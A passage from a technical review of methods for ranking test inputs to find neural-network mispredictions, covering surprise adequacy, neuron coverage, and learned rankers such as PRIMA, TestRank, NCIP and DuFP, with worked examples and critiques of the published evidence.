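DSA is slow because it compares every new trace with every training trace. Ranking 10,000 digits against 60,000 training images takes 600 million distance calculations, and Weiss and Tonella calculate that a fast parallel version could need more than 98 gigabytes of memory at its peak. Kernel density estimation also needs all the training traces, and it becomes numerically unstable when the layer has many neurons, so testers usually drop the neurons that vary least. MDSA computes its mean and covariance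 once, so the time per input doesn't depend on the size of the training data.

With more efficient code, Weiss and colleagues cut the time DSA takes to score 10,000 digits on a laptop from 4 minutes 44 seconds to 13 seconds, without changing the scores. They also found that using only a random third of the training data lowered the AUC for telling adversarial digits from ordinary ones by less than 1%.

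There is no such shortcut for choosing the layer. In their 2018 experiments, Kim and colleagues measured how well surprise in each layer separated adversarial images from ordinary ones. For digits altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for very small changes that fool the network, LSA had an AUC of 0.996 in a pooling layer but 0.38 in the last hidden layer. An AUC below 0.5 means the altered digits tended to get lower surprise scores than the ordinary ones.

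The best layer also changed with the attack. On CIFAR-10, one late layer gave LSA an AUC of 0.998 for one attack and 0.52 for a close variant. DSA more often benefited from a deep layer, but not always. Choosing the layer this way requires examples of the failures, so a tester who doesn't know what kind of failure to expect can't do it.

Retraining the same network can also change the scores. Weiss and colleagues trained 100 digit classifiers that differed only in the random elements of training. LSA's AUC for telling adversarial digits from ordinary ones ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, while DSA's varied by only 0.023. They advise computing LSA on several trained networks and averaging the results, but this takes more computation and evaluates a group of networks when the tester may care about just one.

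### Ranking by the score or covering its range

Kim and colleagues designed surprise adequacy mainly to judge whole test sets, which they wanted to range from familiar inputs to very unfamiliar ones. They divided the range of scores, up to a chosen maximum, into equal bins and defined surprise coverage as the share of bins that contain at least one input. When they added five sets of adversarial digits to the ordinary test set, coverage based on LSA rose from 29.5% to 62%. *ADEPT* (2026), a software framework for assessing test sets, still includes LSA and DSA for this purpose.

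Ranking inputs by their raw scores is a different use of them and can give very different results. Suppose eight inputs have scores of 0.3, 0.8, 1.2, 1.7, 2.1, 2.6, 3.2 and 3.9, and the network gets the last two wrong. Ranking by raw score puts these two first, for an APFD of 0.875, the highest possible here.

Now divide the range from 0 to 4 into four bins of width 1, so that each bin holds two inputs. There are two usual ways to turn coverage into an order:

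- The total method ranks each input by how many bins it covers. Every input covers exactly one, so all eight tie and the order is random.
- The additional method keeps choosing an input that covers a new bin. The first four choices therefore include one input from each bin, in no particular order. All the bins are then full, and the other four inputs tie.

The additional method puts one misprediction in the first half of the order and the other in the second half. If ties are broken at random, the mispredictions' average positions are 2.5 and 6.5, which gives an expected APFD of 0.5, the same as for a random order. The bins still identify the last two inputs as the most surprising, but neither method uses that information.

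Weiss and Tonella left out the total method because each input would have covered exactly one of their 1,000 bins. The additional method does somewhat better than chance on real data, probably because most inputs fall into a few low bins, while the surprising ones are spread over many and so are more often the first in their bin. On ordinary digits, its APFD was roughly 0.65 for both DSA and per-class LSA, far below the 0.925 and 0.875 for the raw scores. Weiss and Tonella nevertheless describe the gap across their experiments as mild.

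The original DeepGini study tested surprise only in its binned form, so its poor results for surprise don't show that ranking inputs by their raw surprise scores works poorly.

### The first experiments

In 2018, Kim and colleagues tested surprise on two image classifiers and two networks that steer a car. The digit classifier was right on 99.31% of its test images and the CIFAR-10 classifier on 82.27%. For each classifier, they sorted the test images by surprise and measured accuracy on growing sets, starting once from the least surprising image and once from the most surprising. Accuracy was lower on the more surprising images. This is their closest experiment to test input prioritization, but they presented the results as curves and did not compare surprise with softmax uncertainty.

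Most of the other evidence came from adversarial images, 10,000 per collection for each of five attacks. A simple classifier learned to recognize these images from their surprise scores. With DSA computed over all neurons, its AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 for digits and between 0.72 and 0.93 for CIFAR-10. Weiss and colleagues later repeated part of this test on digits and added realistic corruptions, such as changes in contrast. DSA's average AUC was 0.97 for adversarial digits and 0.84 for corrupted ones, while LSA's was 0.92 and 0.78. Both tests count detecting an altered image as a success, even if the network still classifies it correctly.

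Kim and colleagues also retrained the networks on 100 altered images at a time, drawn either from the whole range of surprise or from only part of it. They reported that a broader range could raise accuracy on adversarial images by up to 77.5%. This gain is relative. Accuracy on one set of adversarial digits was 15.60% after retraining on images from the lowest quarter of the range, and still only 27.69% after retraining on images from the whole range. The whole range gave the best result in 13 of 23 comparisons. This modestly supports retraining on varied images but is little evidence about which inputs to check first.

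### Skipping labels at Hyundai

The 2020 study by Kim and colleagues applied surprise adequacy at Hyundai Motor, where engineers were developing a semantic segmentation network to assign each pixel of an image a class such as road, lane line or vehicle. Labels are expensive because people colour in the regions by hand. At the public prices of a Google labelling service, with three workers per image, one second of video would have cost roughly $300 to $600 to label.

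The researchers trained the network on 16,549 images from fisheye cameras on a car and tested it on 2,186 more. They treated each pixel as a separate input and recorded its trace in the layer just before the final classification. To limit computation, they sampled 10,000 training traces for each class. For each class that the network predicted in a new image, they sampled 1,000 pixels and averaged their surprise to get the image's score for that class.

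They compared these scores with intersection over union (IoU), the usual measure of segmentation quality. For vehicles, IoU is the number of pixels that both the network and the human annotator marked as vehicle, divided by the number that at least one of them marked. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0.

More surprising images tended to have lower IoU. The rank correlation between MDSA and IoU was −0.72 for road, −0.61 for road markings, −0.56 for vehicles and −0.46 for lanes. A rank correlation of −1 would mean that ranking the images from least to most surprising also ranked them from highest to lowest IoU. LSA gave similar results but processed only 249 pixels a second, compared with 54,980 for MDSA.

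The researchers then simulated a policy of leaving the images with the lowest MDSA unlabelled and accepting the network's segmentation of them as correct. Since they had human labels for all the images, they could check which errors this policy would have missed. When they skipped 40% of the images, the average vehicle IoU among the skipped images was almost 0.9. When they skipped up to 50%, fewer than 5% of the skipped images had an IoU below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markings. They concluded that Hyundai could skip 30–50% of the labelling with a negligible effect on measured accuracy.

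This supports the policy if the aim is to estimate average quality. Accepting 40% of the images as perfect when their true average is 0.9 raises the estimated vehicle IoU of the whole set by only 0.04. But a developer can't tell from an average how bad the worst skipped images are. The test set had 972 images with vehicles, so skipping 40% of them would leave about 389 unlabelled. Suppose the network missed every vehicle in 19 of these and scored an average of 0.946 on the other 370. The average for the skipped images would still be 0.9, and the share below 0.5 would still be under 5%, but Hyundai would have accepted the network's output on those 19 images as correct. The published figures don't show whether this happened.

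IoU can also hide a failure within a single image, because it pools all the pixels of a class. If the network correctly marks a nearby lorry of 20,000 pixels and misses a distant motorcycle of 500, the vehicle IoU is 20,000/20,500, or about 0.98. The surprise score has a related weakness. It averages over the pixels that the network *predicted* to be vehicle, so the motorcycle's pixels count only towards the score of whatever class the network gave them, where a few hundred unusual pixels may have little effect on the average.

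The paper doesn't compare the policy with skipping images at random. If the network segments most images well, few of the skipped images would be badly segmented even if they were chosen at random, so the 5% figure alone doesn't show how much the surprise score helped. The correlations are better evidence that the score helped.

The researchers also tested whether surprising images are more useful for retraining. They started from 16,750 images and added 1,675, 3,375 or 5,025 images that contained vehicles, chosen for high surprise, for low surprise or at random. IoU for vehicle bodies rose from 0.383 to between 0.425 and 0.442 in every case. High-surprise images gave the best result when 1,675 were added, low-surprise images when 3,375 were added, and random images when 5,025 were added. Each case had one training run and the differences were small, so the experiment gives no clear reason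 to prefer surprising images.

### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous ones

The Hyundai researchers looked at the 5% of images with the highest surprise and the 5% with the lowest. The high-surprise images included roads under complex shadow patterns, scenes with several vehicles, and strong headlights at night. The low-surprise images mostly showed bare road, without other vehicles or shadows. An engineer might expect the first group to be more dangerous, and the correlations suggest that the network did worse on such images on average. Two imagined cases show how surprise can still be a poor guide to danger.

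In the first case, sunlight through a railing casts a lattice of shadows across an empty road. The training data contain nothing like it, so the image ranks near the top. But the network marks the road and the lanes correctly, and the annotator spends several minutes labelling the pixels of an image that reveals no error. In 2018, Kim and colleagues gave the more extreme example of a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animal photographs. They argued that a good test should be surprising, but not too surprising, so they set an upper limit on the range of surprise coverage. A ranking by raw score has no such limit and would put the traffic sign first.

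In the second case, a plain grey trailer stands across an ordinary road on a clear day, and the network classifies the trailer's pixels as road. If the trailer's smooth surface produces nearly the same traces as tarmac, the surprise is low. The image ranks among the scenes of bare road, and under the simulated policy nobody would label it. The evaluation would record the segmentation as perfect, even though the car might drive into the trailer.

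The altered digits that looked more familiar than ordinary ones show that a network can misread an input even when its surprise is not high. When surprise is measured in the last hidden layer, this is partly because the final output depends only on the trace in that layer. If a trailer and a stretch of tarmac have the same trace there, they get the same softmax scores, and neither surprise nor uncertainty reveals the error.

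An earlier layer may still register the difference, as the pooling layer did for the altered digits. But it may also register differences that don't matter, such as the shadows of the railing, and the tester would then have to label more harmless images before reaching the trailer.

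## Ranking by neuron coverage

Neuron coverage also uses the activity inside a network, but it counts the parts that a test activates instead of measuring how unusual the activity is. The idea comes from code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that a set of tests executes. Programmers value code coverage because a test can't reveal a bug in a line it never runs. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) mention in *DeepGauge* that a European space standard requires 100% statement coverage for software at two levels of criticality.

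Code coverage is not very informative for a neural network, because the same lines of code process every input. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that for most of the networks they tested, a single random input executed all of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed counting activated neurons instead of executed lines.

### Unexecuted lines and inactive neurons

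Unlike a line of code that no test executes, a neuron below the activation threshold can still affect a test result, because the network computes every neuron for every input and passes the values on. With a threshold of 0.5, a neuron at 0.4 counts as uncovered even though its value helps determine the prediction.

Pei and colleagues defend the analogy by pointing out that a neuron's influence on later neurons shrinks with its output and disappears at zero. But an output of zero can itself be an error. If a neuron that normally responds to pedestrians outputs zero for a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, the network has computed the wrong value, yet the neuron counts as uncovered. The nearest equivalent in a program, a line that runs and returns the wrong answer, would count as covered.

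Neuron coverage can also miss errors that occur only when certain neurons are active together. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces and has one neuron for noses and another for red things. A clown's red nose would activate both, and if the network then called the clown a car, ordinary tests would probably never reveal the error, because red noses are rare. But a photograph of a pale face and one of a red car would cover both neurons without testing the clown. Thirty neurons that can each be on or off have more than a billion combinations, and basic neuron coverage doesn't measure which of them have been tested.

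*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) describes another difference. Testers who rely on code coverage assume that inputs which exercise the same code mostly pass or fail together, so one test can represent the rest. This assumption fails for adversarial images, because a change too small to see can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

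### Five ways to count

Basic neuron coverage is the fraction of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold *t*. It depends heavily on the choice of *t*. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which one input's coverage falls from 0.67 to 0.17 when *t* rises from 0 to 0.75.

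DeepGauge added finer measures. Three of them first record the lowest and highest value that each neuron takes on the training data.

- *k*-multisection coverage divides each neuron's training range into *k* equal sections and gives the share of all sections that the tests reach.
- Boundary coverage counts the regions below and above the training range, two per neuron, and gives the share that the tests reach.
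- Strong activation coverage counts only the regions above the range, one per neuron.
- Top-*k* coverage gives the share of neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one test. It needs no training data.

Suppose a neuron's values ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and *k* is 5. Tests that produce 1, 1.5 and 7 reach two of the five sections, so the neuron's *k*-multisection coverage is 0.4. A fourth test that produces 12 leaves that figure unchanged, but it raises the neuron's boundary coverage from 0 to 0.5 and its strong activation coverage from 0 to 1.

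Other coverage measures count interactions between neurons. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) includes one adapted from modified condition/decision coverage, a strict criterion for testing ordinary programs. It counts pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, according to whether a change in one affects the other. This partly addresses the clown problem, but it adds many more things to cover.

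### From coverage to an order

All these measures describe a set of tests. To rank single inputs, testers use the same total and additional methods as for surprise coverage, but here one input can cover many neurons. The additional method therefore starts with the input that has the most coverage and repeatedly picks the one that adds the most new coverage.

Take three inputs, five neurons and a threshold of 0.5.

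| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | Neurons covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1, 2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5 |

The total method gives the order A, B, C. The additional method also starts with A, but it puts C second because C adds neuron 5 and B adds no new neurons. Labeling inputs in this order exposes an error on C one label sooner than with the total method, but an error on B one label later. With a threshold of 0.15, every input covers four neurons, so the total method ranks them equally.

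The additional method is slow. For a pool of 10,000 inputs, it examines 10,000 coverage profiles to make the first choice, 9,999 to make the second and so on, for about 50 million examinations in all. Aghababaeyan and colleagues remark that a few inputs are usually enough to reach high neuron coverage. Once the chosen inputs have covered everything the pool can cover, the method can't rank the remaining inputs because they all tie. Some testers then rank them by the total method.

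The total method ranks inputs in exactly opposite orders under *k*-multisection and boundary coverage. An input gives each neuron one value, so under *k*-multisection coverage it reaches one section per neuron, or none if the value lies outside the training range. In a network of 100 neurons, all inputs that stay within every range tie at 100 sections, and an input with three neurons out of range reaches only 97 and ranks below them. Boundary coverage ranks that input above them, because it reaches three outer regions and they reach none. Under top-*k* coverage, the total method gives no order, since every input has *k* most active neurons in each layer.

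Neither method uses information about errors, so they put mispredicted inputs first only if those inputs happen to activate more neurons, or different ones. The worst coverage ranking in the original DeepGini study placed nearly all the correctly predicted inputs ahead of the mispredicted ones.

### Does higher coverage find more errors?

Most of the early evidence for coverage came from adversarial images. DeepGauge used four algorithms to attack five networks for two image collections, and found that adding the altered images to the ordinary test set raised coverage. It inferred that higher coverage may mean a better chance of detecting defects.

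*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) disputes the inference. If a tester divides the space of possible activations finely, the available natural inputs occupy very little of it, while adversarial examples occur throughout. A search for adversarial examples will therefore find them wherever it looks, including in uncovered regions. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, the same study found no significant correlation between coverage and the misclassification rate on natural inputs, and attributed the success of high-coverage tests mostly to the adversarial search that produced them.

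Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the effect of deliberately raising coverage. They modified two standard attack algorithms to make more neurons fire, by adding a term that rewards evenly spread activations. They used these algorithms to generate 2,095 test suites, with more than 200,000 images in total, for six classifiers and two steering networks. They then measured how coverage correlated with three qualities of the suites.

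| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success in fooling the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of predictions over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The two columns use different standards, because only positive correlations had to be strong to count. For success in fooling the network, 29 results fall in neither column. The added term and the attack also change the same image for different goals, so some of the lost success may come from that conflict and not from coverage itself. The experiment is good evidence against making coverage a goal when generating tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim only that, and they say explicitly that they don't consider coverage useless. The experiment is less relevant to ranking, which doesn't change the images.

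*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) examined whether coverage is linked to robustness, a network's ability to keep its prediction when the input changes slightly. According to the 2025 survey, the study compared coverage on the original test sets with two estimates of robustness and found only weak correlations. The estimates were the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes, and the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest change that could alter the prediction. A later study in the survey found that adding inputs that raise coverage did not necessarily make a network more robust. A high-coverage test set could still expose many errors in a fragile network, because coverage is a property of the test set and robustness is a property of the network.

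Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether neuron coverage correlates with the number of faults a test set reveals, using five networks and four datasets of natural images. They counted each cluster of similar mispredictions as one fault. Coverage correlated with neither the number of faults nor the diversity of the images in the test set. One measure of image diversity, which they computed without running the network under test, did correlate with the number of faults.

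### The trouble with test set size

Adding a test to a set can never lower the set's coverage under the measures above or the number of errors it finds, so both tend to rise with the size of the set. If a network gets 10% of a pool wrong, a random set of 10 inputs contains one misprediction on average, and a random set of 1,000 contains 100. The larger set will nearly always have higher coverage too, even if coverage is unrelated to errors.

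Researchers who study ordinary programs have argued for years about how code coverage, test set size and bug detection are related. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) review the dispute in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. In one experiment, Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random test sets from five Java projects. Coverage correlated moderately to strongly with the detection of artificial bugs when they ignored test set size, but only negligibly to moderately among sets of equal size.

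Chen, Gopinath and colleagues think it is a mistake to compare only test sets of the same size, because developers don't write tests in order to reach a certain number of them. Correlations can also mislead, because they can't get near 1 when one of the two variables is a yes or no, such as whether a set detects a given bug. If 90% of the sets detect the bug and the other variable follows a bell curve, the highest possible correlation is 0.58. In one example, 23 of the 6,068 available tests could detect a real bug. About 91% of random sets containing a tenth of the tests included at least one of those 23, so even a perfect measure would have looked mediocre.

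These objections are somewhat weaker when the tests are inputs to a neural network. A labelling budget is a number of inputs, so equal size is the natural basis for comparison. Studies of networks also usually count many mispredictions rather than record a single yes or no, which avoids that ceiling. A ranking removes the problem altogether, because at every point in the order the tester has labelled as many inputs as with a random order of the same pool, and can compare the errors found.

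Most of the equal-size studies of networks that the 2025 survey describes are unfavourable to neuron coverage. One study varied the share of adversarial images in test sets of fixed size. Surprise coverage rose with that share, but neuron coverage did not. Neuron coverage and *k*-multisection coverage did rise with the number of classes in the set, at least while that number was small, so they seem to measure a crude kind of variety.

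*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* reviews 89 papers on the subject and concludes that coverage of a network's structure is only weakly linked to robustness and fairness, and that raising coverage doesn't necessarily reveal more errors. The survey gives this as a reason why few researchers use coverage to prioritize or select tests, and recommends combining it with other signals, such as how likely an input seems to cause an error.

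Newer measures also have problems. Neural Coverage, from 2023, uses the variances and correlations of neuron outputs within a layer instead of counting neurons. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a critical review from 2026, objects that adding a test can lower the Neural Coverage value and that the value can depend on the order in which tests are added. The additional method would then lack a stable meaning, because the gain from an input could be negative or depend on the order of earlier choices.

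### What coverage can still do

Pei and colleagues, who invented neuron coverage, used it to generate tests and did not design it to rank a pool of existing ones. Their program altered an unlabelled image step by step to make one network disagree with others trained for the same task and to activate an inactive neuron. The program could detect errors without labels because, when the networks disagreed, at least one had to be wrong. It found thousands of errors. In one, a driving network steered correctly on an image but towards a guardrail on a slightly darker copy.

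They also didn't expect coverage to find errors by itself. They wrote that high coverage alone might produce few errors, while a search for disagreement alone might keep finding the same root cause in different forms, so they used coverage to add variety. Coverage ranks mispredictions poorly, but it could still add variety. The clusters of Aghababaeyan and colleagues are evidence against this, since they measure the variety of causes fairly directly. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) is more favourable to coverage and finds that neuron-based coverage and measures such as surprise coverage complement each other.

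Coverage also works without a softmax output, so a tester can apply it to a network that outputs a steering angle. Unlike surprise scores, basic and top-*k* coverage don't require the training data. The tester still needs access to the neurons' activations, and a company that supplies a finished model may not grant it.

Coverage is most interesting for safety because it could flag an altered input that the network classifies with confidence. An attack may push the top softmax score to 0.99 while driving some neuron far above any value it took in training. Every uncertainty score would rank this input near the bottom, but strong activation coverage would rank it higher.

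How often this happens is less clear. The DeepGauge experiment added adversarial images to an existing test set, so coverage could not have fallen. In DeepXplore, the generated images had on average 34.4% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs and 33.2% higher than the same number of adversarial ones. The random and adversarial inputs must therefore have had nearly the same coverage, which suggests that the basic measure differs little between the two kinds of input.

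Boundary and strong activation coverage are more promising here because, like surprise adequacy, they compare an input with the training data. But they check one neuron at a time. Suppose two neurons each ranged from 0 to 10 in training and always had nearly equal values. An altered image that sets one to 1 and the other to 9 is unlike anything in the training data, so its Mahalanobis distance from that data would be large. But both values are within their training ranges, so the image covers no outer region and gets no priority.

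## Rankings that are learned or combine several signals

Each ranking described so far applies a fixed formula to one signal: the softmax output, the distance from the training data, or the neurons an input activates. Other methods alter the network and record which predictions change, learn from inputs that people have already checked, or add up signals that miss different errors. Each of these needs more labels, training data, saved copies of the network or computing time than a softmax score does.

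### Altering the network and the input

PRIMA, published in 2021, adapts mutation testing, in which programmers plant small bugs in a program to see whether its tests fail.

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the network, for instance by adding noise to its weights or blocking some neurons.
2. Make slightly altered copies of each input.
3. Count how often each kind of alteration changes the predicted class.
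4. Pass the counts to a ranker, a second model that has learned from labelled inputs which patterns of change go with errors, and sort the pool by its output.

Suppose one photograph's predicted class stays the same under 98 of 100 alterations, and another's under only 60. The second photograph is probably closer to a decision boundary, so PRIMA would normally rank it higher. The ranker matters because some alterations indicate errors better than others, and nobody knows in advance which ones do.

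PRIMA's developers tested it on 36 subjects, each a trained network with a set of test inputs, and then at a car manufacturer on four networks that recognize driving scenes. They report that PRIMA ranked inputs better than earlier methods, and they take the manufacturer trial as evidence that it is practical. But four networks are a small sample, and the scoring again counted mispredictions regardless of their consequences.

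PRIMA is also slow. Li and colleagues (2026) needed 32 minutes to rank 10,000 clothing images with it, while DeepGini took 0.03 seconds. They couldn't run PRIMA's published code on their transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A related method, *CertPri* (Zheng, Chen and Jin, 2023), ranks inputs by how hard they are to move through the network's feature space, the space of values in an inner layer. It took 15 minutes on the same images because it perturbs each input separately.

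Small alterations to an input may not reveal an error caused by a wrong rule. A network that calls every animal on sand a camel will probably still call a horse on a beach a camel after a little noise is added. The ranker can correct for this only if its labelled examples include errors that persist under these alterations. If the labelled errors are all of one common kind, such as blurred images whose predicted class flips under noise, the ranker will rely on such flips and give little weight to the signs of other errors.

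### Learning from the neighbours

Li and colleagues (2021) built TestRank to find what they call remote failures, which are errors far from any decision boundary. A network usually makes these errors with high confidence. They may occur because the training data included too few examples of some kind of input. If the network has already misclassified several similar inputs, a tester has reason to suspect the next one, even when the network's confidence is high.

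TestRank works in five steps.

1. Train a separate network, without labels, to turn each image into a vector such that similar images get similar vectors.
2. Link each image to the 100 images with the most similar vectors, giving closer ones more weight.
3. Mark the labelled images as right or wrong, according to the prediction of the network under test.
4. Train a graph neural network, which passes information along the links, to predict these marks. It produces a summary of each image's neighbourhood.
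5. Give a small classifier both this summary and the raw class scores of the network under test. The classifier estimates the chance of an error, and TestRank sorts the pool by that estimate.

To save time, the method can leave out links between unlabelled images, since those images have no marks. With 8,000 labelled and 31,000 unlabelled images, this cuts the number of comparisons from about 1.5 billion to 312 million. Li and colleagues (2021) found that leaving out these links lowered their score by less than 1% on average. Taking the vectors from the network under test instead of a separate one lowered the score by 6%.

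When a network confidently classifies a whole group of horse images as birds, smoothing scores over neighbours can't move the group up the ranking, but TestRank can if someone has labelled a few of the images.

The labels TestRank learns from are expensive. In the experiments, it used 8,000 labeled images from CIFAR-10, 10,000 of house numbers or 1,500 from STL-10, in each case about a fifth of the images set aside for testing. A developer who has labels from an earlier round of testing can reuse them. Anyone else would have to pay for them before the ranking begins, and could instead spend the same money checking DeepGini's first 8,000 choices on CIFAR-10.

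The study trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers, two of them on samples that deliberately over-represented some classes. TestRank's test relative coverage, averaged over budgets up to the number of errors, was 9% higher than DeepGini's for the classifier trained on the ordinary sample, and 20% and 14% higher for the other two. The under-trained classes that the researchers found by hand were in one of those two classifiers. The larger gains therefore probably came partly from errors clustered in a few weak classes, since such errors are easy to learn from examples.

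TestRank has fewer examples of rare failures to learn from. If a kind of failure accounts for one input in 10,000, a random sample of 8,000 labelled inputs has a 45% chance of containing none. Even if the sample contains one, that example may be the only error among an input's 100 neighbours. It also has almost no effect on training compared with the roughly 2,400 ordinary errors that a classifier with 70% accuracy makes on such a sample. An input with a confident output and correctly classified neighbours then looks safe on both signals, so TestRank may rank a rare failure even lower than DeepGini would.

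### Using the history of training

*Prioritizing Test Inputs for DNNs Using Training Dynamics* (2024) presents TDPR, which records each test input's learning trajectory, meaning how the network's prediction for it changed during training. One image may have kept the same predicted class since early in training, while another switched between "cat" and "dog" until the last few rounds, a difference the finished network's output doesn't show. TDPR relies on the finding that inputs that reveal errors tend to have different trajectories from the rest. It turns each trajectory into a set of features, from which a ranker learns to put inputs that reveal errors first.

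It therefore needs checkpoints from throughout training as well as labels. The ranker has the same weakness as TestRank's. If the model's predictions for all the labelled errors switched class late in training, the ranker has no example from which to learn that a steady prediction can be wrong.

NCIP, the method in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, uses checkpoints but no labels. It first chooses 30 checkpoints from the last 90% of those saved. The choice depends on the network's final layer, which has a weight vector for each class. Late in training, these vectors tend to spread out until the angles between them are nearly equal, which is part of a pattern called neural collapse. For each checkpoint, NCIP computes the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors and takes the standard deviation. Starting with the final checkpoint, it repeatedly adds the one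 whose standard deviation differs most from those already chosen, so that the set covers different stages of neural collapse.

NCIP then measures how far each input's softmax output moved:

instability = average over the checkpoints of ½ Σ |score at the checkpoint − final score|

where the sum runs over the classes. Suppose the final output is (0.9, 0.1), and two earlier checkpoints gave (0.3, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.4). The three differences from the final output, counting the final checkpoint itself, are 0, 0.6 and 0.3, so the instability is 0.3. An input that scored (0.9, 0.1) at every checkpoint has an instability of zero, although DeepGini can't tell the two apart.

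The ranking score adds this to the uncertainty of the final network:

NCIP = z(instability) + z(1 − margin)

where z converts each value into standard deviations above or below the pool's average, so that the two parts are on the same scale.

The study scored each method on 14 pairs of datasets and networks by dividing the area under its detection curve by the area for a perfect order. On ordinary data, NCIP averaged 0.909, DeepGini 0.883 and TDPR 0.875. NCIP beat every other method on 13 of the 14 pairs, but on only 9 when the score covered the first 500 inputs. Choosing the checkpoints by their arrows raised the score more than adding the margin did. Instability alone averaged 0.885, hardly better than DeepGini, and choosing the checkpoints raised that average to 0.903. About half of that gain came from a single classifier of film reviews.

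NCIP doesn't learn from labelled failures, so a sample full of common errors can't skew its ranking. But it can miss errors that persist throughout training. If a network learns early to treat sand as evidence of a camel and never unlearns this, it gives the horse on the beach the same confident output at every checkpoint, and both parts of the score are low.

MetaSel compares a network at only two stages, before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of new data). Inputs on which the two versions behave differently are more likely to be misclassified, because fine-tuning has moved the decision boundaries near them.

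### Adding ambiguity and atypicality

Li and colleagues (2026) introduced DuFP, which combines two scores derived from labelled training data. The first is high when another class fits an input nearly as well as the predicted class. The second is high when the input is unlike the training examples of the predicted class.

DuFP takes the activation trace from the network's last hidden layer and scales it to length 1. For each class *c*, it finds the distance *r*<sub>c</sub> from this trace to the *k*-th nearest training trace of that class. The method sets *k* to a fixed share η of the class's training examples, which works out at about 7 of the 6,000 images in each clothing class. The estimated density of the class around the new trace is then

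density<sub>c</sub> = η / (*V* × *r*<sub>c</sub><sup>*d*</sup>)

where *d* is the number of neurons in the layer and *V* is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in *d* dimensions. A short distance means that many training examples are close by. Multiplying each density by the class's share of the training data, and dividing by the total over all classes, gives an estimated probability *P*<sub>c</sub> for each class. The two scores are

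ambiguity = *P*<sub>rival</sub> / *P*<sub>predicted</sub>

atypicality = 1 / density<sub>predicted</sub>

where the rival is the most probable class other than the predicted one. DuFP takes the logarithm of each score, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 across the pool, and combines them:

DuFP = (1 − λ) × ambiguity + λ × atypicality

The default λ is 0.2, so ambiguity counts for four times as much.

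With two classes of equal size, ambiguity is (*r*<sub>predicted</sub> / *r*<sub>rival</sub>)<sup>*d*</sup>. The following example uses a layer of two neurons and omits the scaling to length 1. Camels are spread over the left of the plane and horses over the right. The network classifies all four of the following images as camels.

| Image | Distance to camels | Distance to horses | Ambiguity | Atypicality (constants left out) | DuFP |
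| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary camel (correct) | 1 | 8 | 0.016 | 1 | 0 |
| Horse near the boundary (wrong) | 1 | 1.25 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Horse seen from above (wrong) | 4 | 32 | 0.016 | 16 | 0.2 |
| Horse on a beach (wrong) | 1 | 8 | 0.016 | 1 | 0 |

Ranking by ambiguity misses the horse seen from above. It is four times as far from each class as the ordinary camel is, so the ratio of the distances is the same. Ranking by atypicality misses the horse near the boundary, because it has camels close by on one side. Ranking by the sum of the two scores finds both horses. Li and colleagues show the same pattern on two interlocking crescents of points, where ambiguity stays low even far outside the training data and atypicality is too low between the crescents.

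Neither score flags the horse on the beach, because its trace lies among the traces of ordinary camels. Combining two signals helps only with errors that at least one of them detects.

The researchers describe most earlier methods as measuring either ambiguity (margin and DATIS) or atypicality (maximum softmax and CertPri), but not both. DATIS also uses nearby training examples, but it then removes redundant choices, so it selects a set of inputs instead of ranking the whole pool. The division is doubtful for the two softmax scores, maximum softmax and margin, because their APFDs differ by less than 0.003 in all of the study's tests.

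DuFP has no ranker to train, but labelled failures still influence it through λ, the weight it gives to atypicality. The researchers chose λ by testing a range of values on a labelled tenth of the training data. Most errors in such a sample are of common kinds, and a value that suits them may give too little weight to strange inputs. For ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, they chose a λ of 0.01. The most atypical image in that pool would score only 0.01 if its ambiguity were zero, and would rank near the bottom.

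### What each method needs

The times below are for CIFAR-10 images. They come from three studies that used different computers, and the TestRank pool was about three times as large as the others, so only large differences in time are meaningful.

| Method | Labelled right-or-wrong examples | Training data | Saved checkpoints | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepGini | no | no | no | under 1 second |
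| PRIMA | yes | only as a source of labels | no | 48 minutes |
| TestRank | yes | only as a source of labels | no | 11 minutes |
| TDPR | yes | only as a source of labels | yes | 9 minutes |
| NCIP | no | no | yes | 53 seconds |
| DuFP | only to set λ | yes | no | 11 seconds |

Most of TDPR's running time is for training its ranker, which took over two hours for one of the largest networks in the NCIP study. NCIP runs every input through 30 copies of the network, which took about six minutes for that same network. DuFP slows down as the training data grow. It took 19 minutes to rank 70,000 encyclopedia entries against 560,000 training entries.

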